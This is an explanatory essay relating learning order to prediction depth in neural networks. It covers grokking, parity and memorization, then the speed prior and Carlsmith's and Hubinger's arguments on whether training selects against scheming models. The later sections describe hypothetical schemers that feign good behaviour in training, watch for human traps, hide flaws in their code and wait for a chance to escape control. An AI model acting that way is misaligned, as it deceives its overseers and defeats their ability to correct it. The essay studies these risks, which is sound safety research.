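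The tests on VGG16 and Pythia 12B also track the iteration learned over the course of training but measure depth only in the finished network. If a network first answers "bird" at step 200 and never changes its answer, we can't infer from the depth measured at step 10,000 how it reached that answer at step 200. It could have used ten layers at first and switched to a three-layer route later, without any change in the iteration learned. To find out whether early learning is shallow when it happens, we need to measure depth at that point in training. The X-ray record does this for groups of images, and the clusters at layers 4 and 40 after a single pass suggest that at least some early learning is shallow from the start.

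## Why the two go together, and cases in which they come apart

There are at least three possible reasons why learning order and prediction depth are correlated. Strong signals may be quick to learn and easy to read off an early layer. The layers near the input may stop changing first, so whatever a network learns late has to go into the upper layers. Or gradient descent may be able to learn a deep computation only when a shallow one already solves part of the task. All three explanations fit the results for ordinary photographs, but their predictions differ in less ordinary cases, such as a simple feature that appears in very few images, or a network with most of its layers frozen.

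### Strong signals are quick to learn and easy to read

A network tends to learn a feature early if the feature is large and many training examples support it. A readout can also detect a large feature at an earlier layer, because the vote among neighbours depends on distances between lists of numbers. Suppose that at some layer the squared distance between two images of the same class is 20 to 30, and that a difference in class adds a fixed amount. If the class feature is large and adds 16, the squared distance to images of other classes is 36 to 46, so all the nearest neighbours come from the right class. If it adds only 1, that distance is 21 to 31, and the vote is little better than chance. Later layers then have to enlarge the feature or remove some of the other differences before the vote can succeed.

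In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, the strength s of a pattern determines how soon the network learns it and also affects how easy the pattern is to read. The hidden layer's activity contains each pattern in proportion to √a, where a is the amount of the pattern learned so far. At the end of training a equals s, so the pattern's contribution to squared distances in the hidden layer is proportional to s. A pattern of strength 4 therefore counts four times as much as one of strength 1 in a search for neighbours. The model shows how speed of learning and ease of reading could go together without either causing the other, although it can't show differences in depth because it has only one hidden layer.

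The same account covers the photograph of a ship with the label "frog". The photograph has a lot in common with those of other ships and little with those of frogs. Chatterjee and Zielinski gave random labels to half of the ImageNet training images and found that the network learned the correctly labelled images much faster and that their gradients agreed more with one another. The vote among neighbours requires a similar kind of agreement, since it matches an image's label only if the image lies near others with that label. The network therefore needs more training steps and more layers to fit a label that similar images don't share.

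### Lower layers reach their final form first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared the layers of a network during training with the same layers at the end. They ran the same images through both versions, which gives every unit a list of numbers, one per image. They kept the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each version, then searched for mixtures of units in one version that correlate as closely as possible with mixtures of units in the other. If the best matches have correlations ρ₁ to ρ_m, the similarity of the two versions is their average,

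(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_m)/m.

In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the layers near the input approached their final activity sooner than the layers above them, except for the very top ones. Raghu and colleagues then tried freezing the layers one by one during training, starting with those nearest the input. In a ten-layer network trained for 100 passes through the data, layer 3 would stop changing after 30 passes and layer 8 after 80. This saved computation, and accuracy on new images improved. So a network can do its late learning in the upper layers alone, though the experiment doesn't show that it would if all the layers could keep changing.

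*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* (Chen et al., 2023) also reports that lower layers converge faster, and attributes this to flatter minima. Near a lower layer's final weights, small changes to them change the loss only gradually, so the layer's gradient stays steady from one step to the next. The paper adds that lower layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of a function and upper layers the rapidly varying parts. Networks also learn slow variations before fast ones, so the parts of a function learned earlier tend to be those learned in lower layers. This link concerns parts of a function, whereas the correlations in the previous section concern examples.

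If the lower layers settle first, they have nearly stopped changing by the time the network learns the later images, so mainly the upper layers can adapt to those images. That would explain why examples learned late settle in late layers. It explains less well why examples learned early settle in early layers, because all the layers change from the first step and an early answer could just as well form in layer 14.

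The meaning of early convergence is also unclear. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several proposed accounts, including that lower layers stay close to their starting weights while upper layers move further away. A layer that hardly moves will resemble its final form early in training even if it has learned very little.

### Functions that shallow networks can't approximate

A deep network can express some functions that a shallow one could express only with an enormous number of units. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, asked whether gradient descent can find such functions. Their main example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds, leaving 2ⁿ pieces. The task is to tell points in the pieces from points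 in the gaps. A deep network can fold the left and right pieces on top of each other, so that the same units handle both, and repeat this at each level. It needs at most 10 units per layer and 2n + 1 layers, so 21 layers are enough for the 1,024 pieces left after ten rounds. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of units that grows exponentially with n.

Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the training points come from. If many of them lie in the large gaps from the first rounds, a shallow network can get those right, which gives training something to start with. If all of them lie in the tiny gaps from the last round, a shallow network does barely better than guessing, and gradient descent fails on the deep network too. It fails because, with high probability, the untrained network's output is a straight line across each of the short pieces that contain the points. Within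 each piece, the two classes have the same average position, so their gradients cancel to zero.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent fails on every Cantor task of this kind that shallow networks can't approximate, and conjectured that the same holds in general. They also tested five-layer networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds. The networks made almost no errors when the gap points were spread evenly over the rounds, and many more when the points were concentrated in the small gaps. For another fractal, the Sierpinski triangle, the distribution of points made no difference once the network was wide enough.

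*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) later proved part of the conjecture. It showed under some technical conditions that if three-layer networks of a certain width can't do even slightly better than guessing on a function, gradient descent can't learn it with a deep network either. But the theorem excludes very little for inputs as large as images, because the width is 2d · αᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and α grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Even with α = 10 and 100 inputs, the width is 2 × 10¹⁰² units, and three-layer networks that wide can approximate nearly anything.

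The simplest version of the principle also has an exception. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks of units that square their input. The task was to compute the product of four particular numbers from a longer list, in which each number was +1 or −1. One hidden layer of these units can't do better than guessing, because it combines the numbers only in pairs. Two hidden layers can multiply the products of two pairs, and when both layers were trained together, the network learned the task in all ten runs, within 20,000 steps. The first layer would get no useful gradient if it were trained by itself. Training therefore doesn't always build a deep computation on top of a shallow one that already works, contrary to what the idea of greedy learning in the first section would suggest. The result doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, because the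 shallow networks in that theorem have ordinary units, which can compute such a product with one hidden layer.

Even where the principle holds, it contributes to the correlation only indirectly. If gradient descent never learns functions that shallow networks can't approximate, those functions never appear in the data. For the functions that a deep network does learn, the principle suggests that the network first learns the part a shallow network could compute. But like the earlier comparisons with small networks, it doesn't show which layers of the deep network compute that part.

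### Parity: one hidden layer and a long search

A function that needs few layers can still take very long to learn, so the principle also doesn't work in reverse. The clearest example is sparse parity, the general form of the task with four numbers. The input is a list of n random signs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner isn't told which k positions matter. One hidden layer with k ordinary units is enough to compute the label.

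The task is hard because a nearly correct guess gets no reward. Suppose the label is x₃x₁₇x₄₀ and a network has picked out x₃x₁₇. This product equals the label when x₄₀ is +1 and has the opposite sign when x₄₀ is −1, so the network is right half the time, the same as if it had picked two irrelevant positions.

| Relevant positions out of 50 | Possible sets of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 19,600 |
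| 6 | 15,890,700 |

Gradient descent finds the relevant positions without trying these sets one by one. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient pushes the weights on those positions slightly differently from the others. These small differences add up during training while accuracy stays near 50%, and accuracy jumps once the relevant weights stand out. In one of their calculations, for even k, the number of examples needed to detect this difference grows roughly as n^(k−1), so two more relevant positions multiply it by about n², or 2,500 for n = 50. In their experiments, with up to 30 inputs and up to four relevant positions, the number of training steps also rose steeply with k, and making the network wider helped only up to a point.

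The same network with one hidden layer can learn to copy position 17 almost at once but need a very long time to learn a product of six positions. The difference in learning time can't come from depth, frequency or size, since the network is the same in both cases, every training example follows the rule, and all the inputs are equally large. However, parity is an artificial task, and Barak and colleagues leave open how often such searches occur within natural tasks.

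A milder version of the same problem appears in real data. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained networks to recognize speech sounds. A network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units, trained on the correct labels, had an error rate of 23.1%, compared with 21.9% for a network with three hidden layers and about as many weights. A second network of the same shape as the first, trained to copy the scores of a group of nine larger networks, had an error rate of 21.6%. With 400,000 units in the single hidden layer, the error rate was 20.0% with copying and 23.6% with labels. One hidden layer could represent the better solutions, but training on the labels didn't find them. Copying makes learning easier because each example comes with a score for all 183 possible labels instead of a single right answer.

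### A common patch and a rare one

Two features can also differ in learning time because one is rare. Imagine two white patches of the same size and brightness in different corners. Each patch always appears with its own label, and the two never appear in the same image. One is in half of the training images and the other is in 1% of them.

In a linear network with one hidden layer and a separate output for each patch, both patches need the same final weights, because both have to produce an output of the same size. But the gradient is an average over all the images, and an image without a patch contributes nothing to the weights for that patch. If p is the share of images with the patch and a₀ the small starting value, the time until the network has half learned the patch is

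t = (T/2p) · ln(1/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, this gives about 6.9T for the common patch and 345T for the rare one, which is 50 times as long. At the end of training, the weights for the two patches are the same, so any test of how the network uses the patches would show the same depth for both.

In real training, images with the rare patch also contain other features, and once the network uses those to classify the images correctly, little gradient is left for learning the patch. Rarity can also affect the measurement. In a training set of 50,000 images, the 1% patch appears in 500, which is enough for a vote among 30 neighbours. A patch in only five images could supply at most five of the 30 votes, and the rest would depend on the image's other features. The answer might then seem to settle late even though the patch is simple.

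In this example, the explanation from strong signals applies more to a patch's size than to its frequency. A larger patch is both quicker to learn and easier to detect, but a more common patch is mainly quicker to learn. The correlation between learning order and depth should therefore be weaker in data where features differ more in frequency than in size.

### Learning first in the top layers

Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a new task, can produce the opposite combination, where examples are learned early but have a high prediction depth. People often freeze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Suppose we freeze layers 1 to 12 of a 16-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits, and train the rest to tell whether a digit leans left or right. If the frozen layers group all the 7s together whichever way they lean, the vote at layer 12 is mixed,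 and the network can separate left-leaning from right-leaning 7s only in layers 13 to 16. It may get the steeply leaning 7s right within 50 steps, but even these have a prediction depth of at least 13.

The choice of task matters here. If the new labels were "even" and "odd", all the neighbours of a 7 at layer 12 would be other 7s, so their vote would be "odd" even before fine-tuning. The prediction depth could then be low as soon as the network learned to give that answer, because the frozen layers already grouped the 7s together.

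Within the last four layers, the images that the network learns first may still settle earliest. Freezing the earlier layers shifts the whole range of settling points to later layers, as in the comparison between networks P and Q. So answers learned early tend to settle in early layers only if training can change those layers or they already contain what the task needs.

### Grokking: learned first, then replaced

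In grokking, a network gets its training examples right early but fails on new ones, and only much later starts to get the new ones right. The standard example is modular addition, which the first section placed among the tasks learned late. The network has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number such as 113, and it trains on only some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b.

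Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this as a competition between two circuits. One memorizes the training sums and the other computes the remainder by a general method. Both give the right answers on the training set, and the network learns the memorizing circuit first. What decides between them in the long run is weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss:

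L = (loss on the training examples) + (λ/2) · ‖θ‖².

Here ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with a smaller norm. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a norm of 20 and the general one a norm of 10. The penalties are then 200λ and 50λ, so even after every training answer is right, training can still lower the loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorizing one.

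Varma and colleagues built a small simulation in which they could set the learning speed and efficiency of each circuit separately. When the general circuit was slower to learn but more efficient, the delayed improvement appeared. When both circuits were learned equally quickly, performance on new examples improved from the start. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew.

The theory also predicts that the amount of training data matters. Each additional training sum raises the norm that the memorizing circuit needs, but not the norm that the general circuit needs. Below some critical size of training set, memorizing should therefore be more efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all the sums until they had learned the general method, then continued training them on a small subset. On small enough subsets, accuracy on the other sums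 fell from 100% to near zero. The drop came at about the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because the strength doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. In other runs, with training sets near the critical size, a few networks stopped at an intermediate level, such as 83% accuracy on new sums.

Usually, the network memorizes first, and the general method later replaces memorizing. When the training set shrinks, memorizing replaces the general method instead. In both cases the later circuit replaces the earlier one because it is more efficient for the data at hand, so for this task the order of learning doesn't determine what the finished network does.

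Depth doesn't decide between the two circuits either, since both run through the same single layer. Efficiency in this sense is separate from both training time and depth, and it doesn't reliably favour shallow circuits. In a chain of layers with one weight each, all equal, the output is the product of the weights and the squared norm is the sum of their squares.

| Layers in the chain | Weight needed for an output of 16 | Squared norm | Squared norm for an output of 1 |
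|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 256 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

The longest chain has the smallest norm when the output is 16, but the shortest chain does when the output is 1. Weight decay can therefore favour a deeper computation when the network has to produce large scores, although the comparison will vary in real circuits, which have many weights per layer.

Varma and colleagues point out limits to their own account. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must be able to favour the general circuit. They also expect larger models to contain many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, in which case there may be no clear moment when one solution replaces another.

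### Where a network stores what it memorizes

Networks settle mislabelled photographs in late layers, so they might also store memorized examples there. The experiments on grokking can't test this, because their networks have only one layer. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested it on deeper image classifiers in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* In one experiment, they reset one layer of a trained network to its weights from earlier in training. If the network then failed on memorized examples, that layer's later changes had been necessary for them. In another, they retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled examples only and checked whether the network still gave the memorized answers.

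Most layers were unnecessary for memorization, and the ones that mattered were generally not the last layers. The memorized answer to a given example often depended on only about five units or filters, which could be in various layers.

This is compatible with late settling. Suppose a few units in layer 3 respond strongly to one photograph of a ship mislabeled "frog". Most of the activity in layer 3 still resembles its response to other ships, so the vote there is "ship". Later layers amplify the response of those units, and at layer 14 the vote changes to "frog". The photograph has a prediction depth of 14, but the weights that single it out are in layer 3. Prediction depth shows where an answer becomes visible to the readout, which may be well after the layer that singles out the example.

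The finding also counts against the early-convergence explanation. If networks stored late-learned examples in the upper layers because the lower layers had stopped changing, the weights for memorized labels should be concentrated near the top.

### The four combinations again

With these cases, the table from the first section looks like this:

| | Settled in early layers | Settled in late layers |
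|---|---|---|
| **Learned early in training** | Photographs typical of their class; a patch in half of the images; the memorizing circuit for modular addition | The first digits learned in fine-tuning with frozen lower layers; perhaps the first images learned with the 0-Hinge loss |
| **Learned late in training** | A patch in 1% of the images; the parity of six positions; the general circuit for modular addition | Photographs with a wrong label |

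Only the entries for typical and mislabelled photographs rest on measurements of both learning order and computational depth. The patches and the frozen layers are thought experiments. Parity and modular addition count as shallow because one layer is enough to compute them, but a deep network trained on them might use several. The table also doesn't show how often a large network, trained in the usual way, learns something early in training but settles it only in its late layers.

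## The speed prior and the argument that scheming costs computation

Line 3 of the chain, that training disfavours schemers, draws on a literature about computer programs, in which "speed" means how few steps a program takes to run.

### Levin's cost and Schmidhuber's prior

Many different programs can print the same string of 0s and 1s. A measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin charges each program for its length and for its running time. If program p is |p| bits long and takes t steps to print the string, then

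cost(p) = |p| + log₂ t.

A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a penalty of 10 + log₂(1,024) = 20 bits. If it runs for 2,048 steps, the penalty is 21 bits, so doubling the running time adds one bit.

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, built a probability distribution on this idea. A prior over strings gives the probability of each string before anyone has seen data. In an older one, due to Ray Solomonoff, every program that prints a string adds 2^(−|p|) to the string's probability, however long it runs, and no computer can calculate the total exactly. Schmidhuber's prior is computable. It rests on a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of at most i bits gets 2^(i−|p|) steps, so it finishes if and only if its cost is at most i. The probability of string x is then

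S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) · Σ_p 2^(−|p|),

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that this equals a simpler sum, up to a constant factor:

S(x) ≈ Σ_p 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

Here are three made-up programs that print the same string.

| Length | Running time | Levin's cost | Contribution to the simpler sum |
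|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 steps | 20 | 2^(−30) |
| 10 bits | 2,048 steps | 21 | 2^(−31) |
| 9 bits | 4,096 steps | 21 | 2^(−30) |

The third program contributes as much as the first, although it runs four times as long, because Schmidhuber's prior in effect counts length twice. A coin-tossing version in Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, helps explain why. A computer starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up its allowance, it tosses a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping on tails. Whenever it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. Each extra bit therefore needs two tosses to go the right way, one to choose the bit and one to restore the allowance. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts length once, in which a program contributes 2^(−|p|)/t. In both versions, doubling the running time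 halves a program's contribution.

None of these formulas includes training time. The t is the time a finished program takes to run, so a program gets the same value whether someone found it in a second or after a year of searching. A search that went through Schmidhuber's phases would reach programs with low values first, but only because the phases sort programs by that value. Gradient descent doesn't work through programs in phases.

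### Four ways to count

Applying this idea to neural networks requires deciding what counts as running time. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) uses "the speed prior" for a class of priors based on four measures. Two are the average number of steps a program takes over a set of inputs and the maximum number it takes on any input. The other two are the size of a circuit of logical operations and its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations from input to output.

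These measures can disagree about which of two programs is faster. Suppose the task is to tell whether 1,024 lamps are all on, when each lamp is on or off at random. One program checks the lamps one at a time and stops at the first one that is off. The other checks whether both lamps in each pair are on, then combines the results in pairs until one answer is left, and never stops early.

| | Average steps | Maximum steps | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
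|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One after another** | 1.5 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| **In pairs** | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 10 |

The first program is far faster on average and the second is far shallower, but they tie on the other two measures. Size and depth can also differ greatly. For example, a table of about a million stored answers, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no choices, is only about 20 choices deep but needs on the order of a million operations.

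The average number of steps is a better measure than the maximum for using speed to select against scheming. Suppose an honest program needs 20, 40, 60 and 100 steps for four tasks. A schemer that solves them the same way but spends 20 extra steps plotting on each of the first three takes 40, 60, 80 and 100. The maximum is 100 for both, because the schemer plots only on tasks where it can do so without exceeding 100 steps. But the honest program averages 55 steps and the schemer 70. Preferring a low average would therefore favour the honest program, if it is among the candidates.

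### The speed argument, premise by premise

One can set out Carlsmith's version of the speed argument in three premises:

1. A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip.
2. This extra reasoning counts against the schemer in training.
3. The disadvantage outweighs whatever advantages a schemer has.

If all three are true, training tends to produce models of other kinds.

For the first premise, Carlsmith distinguishes three sorts of extra reasoning. Schemers have to decide to do well in training. They also have to check whether to stop pretending, which must include spotting traps that humans have set. Some may also undermine human control early, for example by hiding flaws in the code they write, and they then have to keep their cover stories consistent.

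Carlsmith expects the decision to do well in training to be fairly easy, since a capable model could reach it in a few steps. The checking could be much harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. Carlsmith compares it to planning a crime in a surveillance state whose police keep trying to trick people into committing one. If the model waits too long, humans have time to improve their safeguards, and too much checking takes it away from its task. Early undermining is harder still, just as a spy would have found it harder to sabotage the Manhattan Project than to pretend to be loyal. But it is optional, and a schemer that skips it can behave exactly like a model whose only goal is to score well. All of this also gets easier if the model is much more capable than the people watching it.

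The second premise can hold in two ways. A schemer may earn less reward because the computation it uses for scheming is not available for the task. Or training may have an inductive bias towards models that compute less, even among models that earn the same reward. Suppose a model can take 10,000 steps in a row and the task needs 6,000. Ten steps of scheming would then not reduce the reward, and only the inductive bias could lead training to disfavor them. If the task could use all 10,000 steps, the scheming might reduce the reward even without that bias.

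### Ten steps in ten thousand

For the third premise, Carlsmith weighs a schemer's extra reasoning against the possible advantage of a simpler aim. Almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to behave well in training, so a schemer's can be very simple. An honest model needs a particular aim, which may take more of the network's weights to represent.

In a rough calculation, Carlsmith assumes a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 steps in a row for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten steps, and the model starts on the task only afterwards, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith also assumes that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a million weights in a network with a trillion, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why saving 0.0001% of the weights should matter more than saving 0.1% of the computation.

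The two percentages measure different resources, however, so comparing them requires a way to convert between the two. Levin's cost provides one, and it reverses the conclusion. Taking 10,000 steps instead of 9,990 adds log₂(10,000/9,990), or about 0.0014 bits. If a simpler aim shortened the schemer's program by one bit, that reduction would be nearly 700 times the penalty for the extra time. The schemer's reasoning would have to double the running time to cancel it out. The imbalance is greater in Schmidhuber's prior, which counts length twice. Carlsmith doesn't rely on either formula, but a speed prior would have to penalize time far more steeply than the original to rule out schemers.

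Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and raises several doubts about it. One is that the model might reason about scheming in parallel with the task. If some units in a layer compute the task while others compute whether to keep pretending, the reasoning uses some of the layer's width but doesn't delay the task, and the ten steps in a row no longer measure the computation it requires.

Memory is another problem for the speed argument, because a model that has once concluded that it should do well in training could store that conclusion and look it up from then on. As *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out, the penalty then shrinks to the computation needed for the lookup. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space, so part of the penalty returns as added complexity. Training might also keep the conclusion, since it leads to good behaviour, but discard the aim that led to it,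 in which case the model would no longer be a schemer. A stored answer is less useful for checking whether there is a chance to escape, because circumstances change.

Carlsmith also doubts that training is sensitive to differences this small. A 0.1% difference in computation could easily be negligible compared with the effects of when training stops or how much reasoning the model can write out. Carlsmith's best guess is still that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler aim, but he has little confidence that either affects the outcome.

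### Every forward pass costs the same

A more basic objection is that training may not have a bias towards speed at all. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticised a different argument, that schemers are likely because they can have such a wide variety of goals. The debate that followed also included criticism of the use of speed priors. Schmidhuber's prior compares programs with different running times, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time stay the same. In an ordinary network, a forward pass involves the same multiplications and additions whether the weights make the model honest or scheming, so neither model is faster. Belrose and Pope think scheming is less likely than many people fear, but this objection weakens one of the reasons for thinking so.

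One reply is to restrict the prior to programs of a fixed size and running time t. Levin's cost is then the program's length plus a constant, so the prior favors only simplicity, and a schemer with a simple aim may do well by that standard.

A better reply is that a model can still divide a fixed amount of computation in different ways. In Carlsmith's calculation, both models have the same 10,000 steps, and the schemer uses ten of them for something other than the task. So the objection doesn't refute the first version of premise 2, in which the schemer gets less reward. That version doesn't depend on a speed prior, but it does require a task hard enough for the lost steps to matter. The extra reasoning might also require larger weights, which weight decay would penalize, but that is not a penalty on running time.

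Total computation is also not fixed for a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each additional word takes another forward pass, so a model that schemes in writing uses more computation. If its developer penalizes long answers during training, the extra running time counts against the model, but only for reasoning that doesn't fit into the forward passes it needs anyway.

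### Adding a penalty on purpose

Developers could build a bias towards speed into training even if ordinary training has none. They could attach a readout to each layer, let the network stop at any layer, and penalize late answers in the loss. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, or making them plan in writing that people can follow.

Such penalties may also make models perform worse. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger imagines a program that learns to predict how balls bounce around in a box. If each ball collides only with its close neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only neighbouring pairs. It fails once the balls mix, while a simpler but slower program that checks every pair still works. An extreme penalty on depth leads to a table of stored answers, which doesn't scheme but is useless on new inputs. To avoid this,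 the prior must also reward simplicity, which again favours the schemer because its aim is simpler.

Hubinger also considers evidence from real networks. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data can fall, rise to a peak near the size at which it just manages to fit the training data, then fall again. If larger networks are assumed to take longer to run, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near the peak in error. A commenter on the post objects that these experiments vary the width of the network, which leaves its speed largely unchanged. Hubinger suggests penalizing depth instead, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well. A moderate limit on depth may therefore reduce performance only slightly. But it would restrict only reasoning that takes many steps in a row, so a model could still scheme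 using computations that run in parallel.

### The fastest program might search for other programs

Even a perfect preference for speed might not exclude schemers. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own aims. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that it could, because the fastest way to solve some problems is to learn.

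Suppose each input to a circuit consists of a new set of labelled pictures and one picture to classify. With enough different inputs, a circuit that stores all the answers becomes larger than one that learns from the labelled pictures each time. The smaller circuit then contains a search for a program that fits the pictures, and a fast search need not find a fast program. If the search tries programs in order of length, it finds a 10-bit program that runs for 5,000 steps within about 2,000 attempts, but may need two billion attempts to find a 30-bit program that runs for 50 steps. Even if each attempt took only one step, finding and running the fast program would take much longer than finding and running the slow one. So selecting the outer circuit for speed can favour simple programs in its inner search. Hubinger expects the simplest programs that solve a hard enough task to be powerful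 optimizers whose simple aims are unlikely to match the intended ones, and which may behave well only in order to be selected.

The formal part of the argument assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well enough on average searches for a policy and then runs it, and that on at least one of the tasks this policy is deceptive. Hubinger combines the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random and then stays with it. A circuit does well enough on the large task exactly when it does well enough on average over the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The large task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

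A reader of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* noted that its proof would work with any other property in place of deception, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof only carries a problem over from a set of tasks to a single task, so the conclusion depends entirely on the assumptions. Another reader questioned the assumption that the circuit searches. People use machine learning, this reader argued, because they can't write down a good program for recognizing images. But the smallest circuit is by definition the smallest one that exists, however hard it would be to find, so it could have built-in rules that a learner would have to look for. Hubinger answered that for a large enough range of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, built-in answers would hardly beat a general method like gradient descent. The second reader agreed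 that a table of answers would be too large, but still expected direct rules to be faster than learning.

Hubinger's argument would no longer hold if the inner search also preferred fast programs, but ensuring that it does is an open problem. The post concludes only that penalties on running time can't guarantee safety by themselves. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger still thinks that moving towards speed would probably make AI systems safer.

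Christiano's post also raises a difficulty that doesn't depend on any inner search. If a daemon is scrambled thoroughly enough, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit containing it into a smaller one that still solves the problem. Christiano presents this as an obstacle to proving that the smallest circuits are safe. But gradient descent also has to run in a reasonable time, so it could leave a scheming model in place even when there is an honest one that uses less computation.

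## Whether learning order or depth is the speed in the speed argument

In the speed argument, a schemer is slow because it does extra reasoning every time it runs. Learning order is measured in training steps and doesn't change how much computation that reasoning takes. If deciding to play along takes ten layers, it takes ten whether the model learned to do this at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000.

In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger defines speed as the amount of computation a model needs when it runs, and sets it aside throughout the part on what models learn first. So learning order is not the speed in the speed argument. It could still affect whether training produces a schemer, because the aims a model learns early might last.

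### Which comes first, the aims or the understanding

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on what it learned first. If it is high, two runs of the same training can end in very different models. If it is low, similar runs end in much the same model, and general preferences, such as one for simplicity or speed, determine which model that is. Hubinger saw evidence for both but leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data got models that sometimes treated new kinds of input quite differently, whereas grokking seems to end in the exact method whatever the network did before.

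*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) directly studies the influence of training history. Brown and Young trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training pipelines, and observed them in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training.

Hubinger's story for high path dependence assumes training so varied that a model can't do well without fully understanding what its developers want. It has five steps:

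1. Early in training, the model picks up proxies, meaning aims that usually go along with the intended one. An agent that is supposed to collect a gold coin learns to head for the right edge of the screen, because the coin is always there.
2. Improving the proxies and improving the model's knowledge of the world both bring diminishing returns, so training does some of each. The model comes to understand its own training while its proxies are still imperfect.
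3. It now knows more about what its developers want than its aims reflect. Any change that makes it act on this knowledge raises its score.
4. One such change is to make a proxy long-term. A model that wants gold coins for ever, and knows that training could alter it, has a reason to do exactly what its developers want for now.
5. From then on, the content of its aim makes no difference to its score, so training no longer corrects it.

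Training could resolve the mismatch in step 3 in other ways, such as by replacing the proxies with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what its developers want. Hubinger thinks this is harder, because the pointer has to be exactly right. For example, a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow a human if a human raised it, even after it learns which animal is its mother. A schemer acts on its knowledge of what its developers want as soon as it has it. Hubinger therefore expects the path to scheming to be the shortest, and his reasoning doesn't depend on running time.

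Learning order can also support the opposite conclusion. During pretraining, language models learn to predict enormous amounts of text. From that text they learn what honesty is and what it means to follow instructions, probably long before they have any long-term aims. When later training begins to give a model aims, gradient descent can attach them to these existing concepts instead of building proxies. Making an aim slightly more long-term would not raise the model's score at this stage. A model that cares about the next two tasks instead of one gains nothing by playing along with training if training will continue for another million tasks, and it may do worse on the current one. On this view, the dangerous order, in which a lasting proxy aim forms before the model understands the intended one, is unlikely.

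The disagreement depends on what gradient descent can reach in small steps. Carlsmith points out that in Hubinger's example, a single change removes the time limit from the model's interest in coins. Gradient descent would move in that direction only if slightly longer time horizons already raised the score, and it isn't clear that they would. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, because a network with so many weights may offer a gradual route that is hard to picture. If it does, some long-term aim is probably close to whatever the model already wants, because such aims are so varied. But the intended aim may be close too, since training has pushed the model towards it from the beginning. If a model wants round gold things today, training may change it to want gold coins today as easily as to want round gold things for ever.

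Pretraining doesn't clearly favour the optimistic side either. The text from which a model learns about honesty also contains a lot about how people train models. Carlsmith notes that a capable model may therefore be close to understanding its own situation when pretraining ends, which would leave its developers little time to shape its aims before it understands that situation.

### How running time could change the path

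All of this assumes that the aim a model learns first can last. Carlsmith describes how a bias towards speed might prevent that. A model could acquire long-term aims and start to scheme, and further training could then gradually turn it into a model whose only aim is a high score on the current task, because such a model can skip the reasoning about the distant future. A bias towards simple aims could do the reverse and turn a model that aims for a high score into a schemer. In either case, the later aim would replace the earlier one, much as the general circuit replaces the memorizing one in modular addition.

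A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how strong the pressure would have to be. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at its tasks, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model schemes in a share p of its attempts. Its average score is r₁ when it schemes, r₀ when it doesn't, and r̄ overall. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its score, then one round of training changes p by

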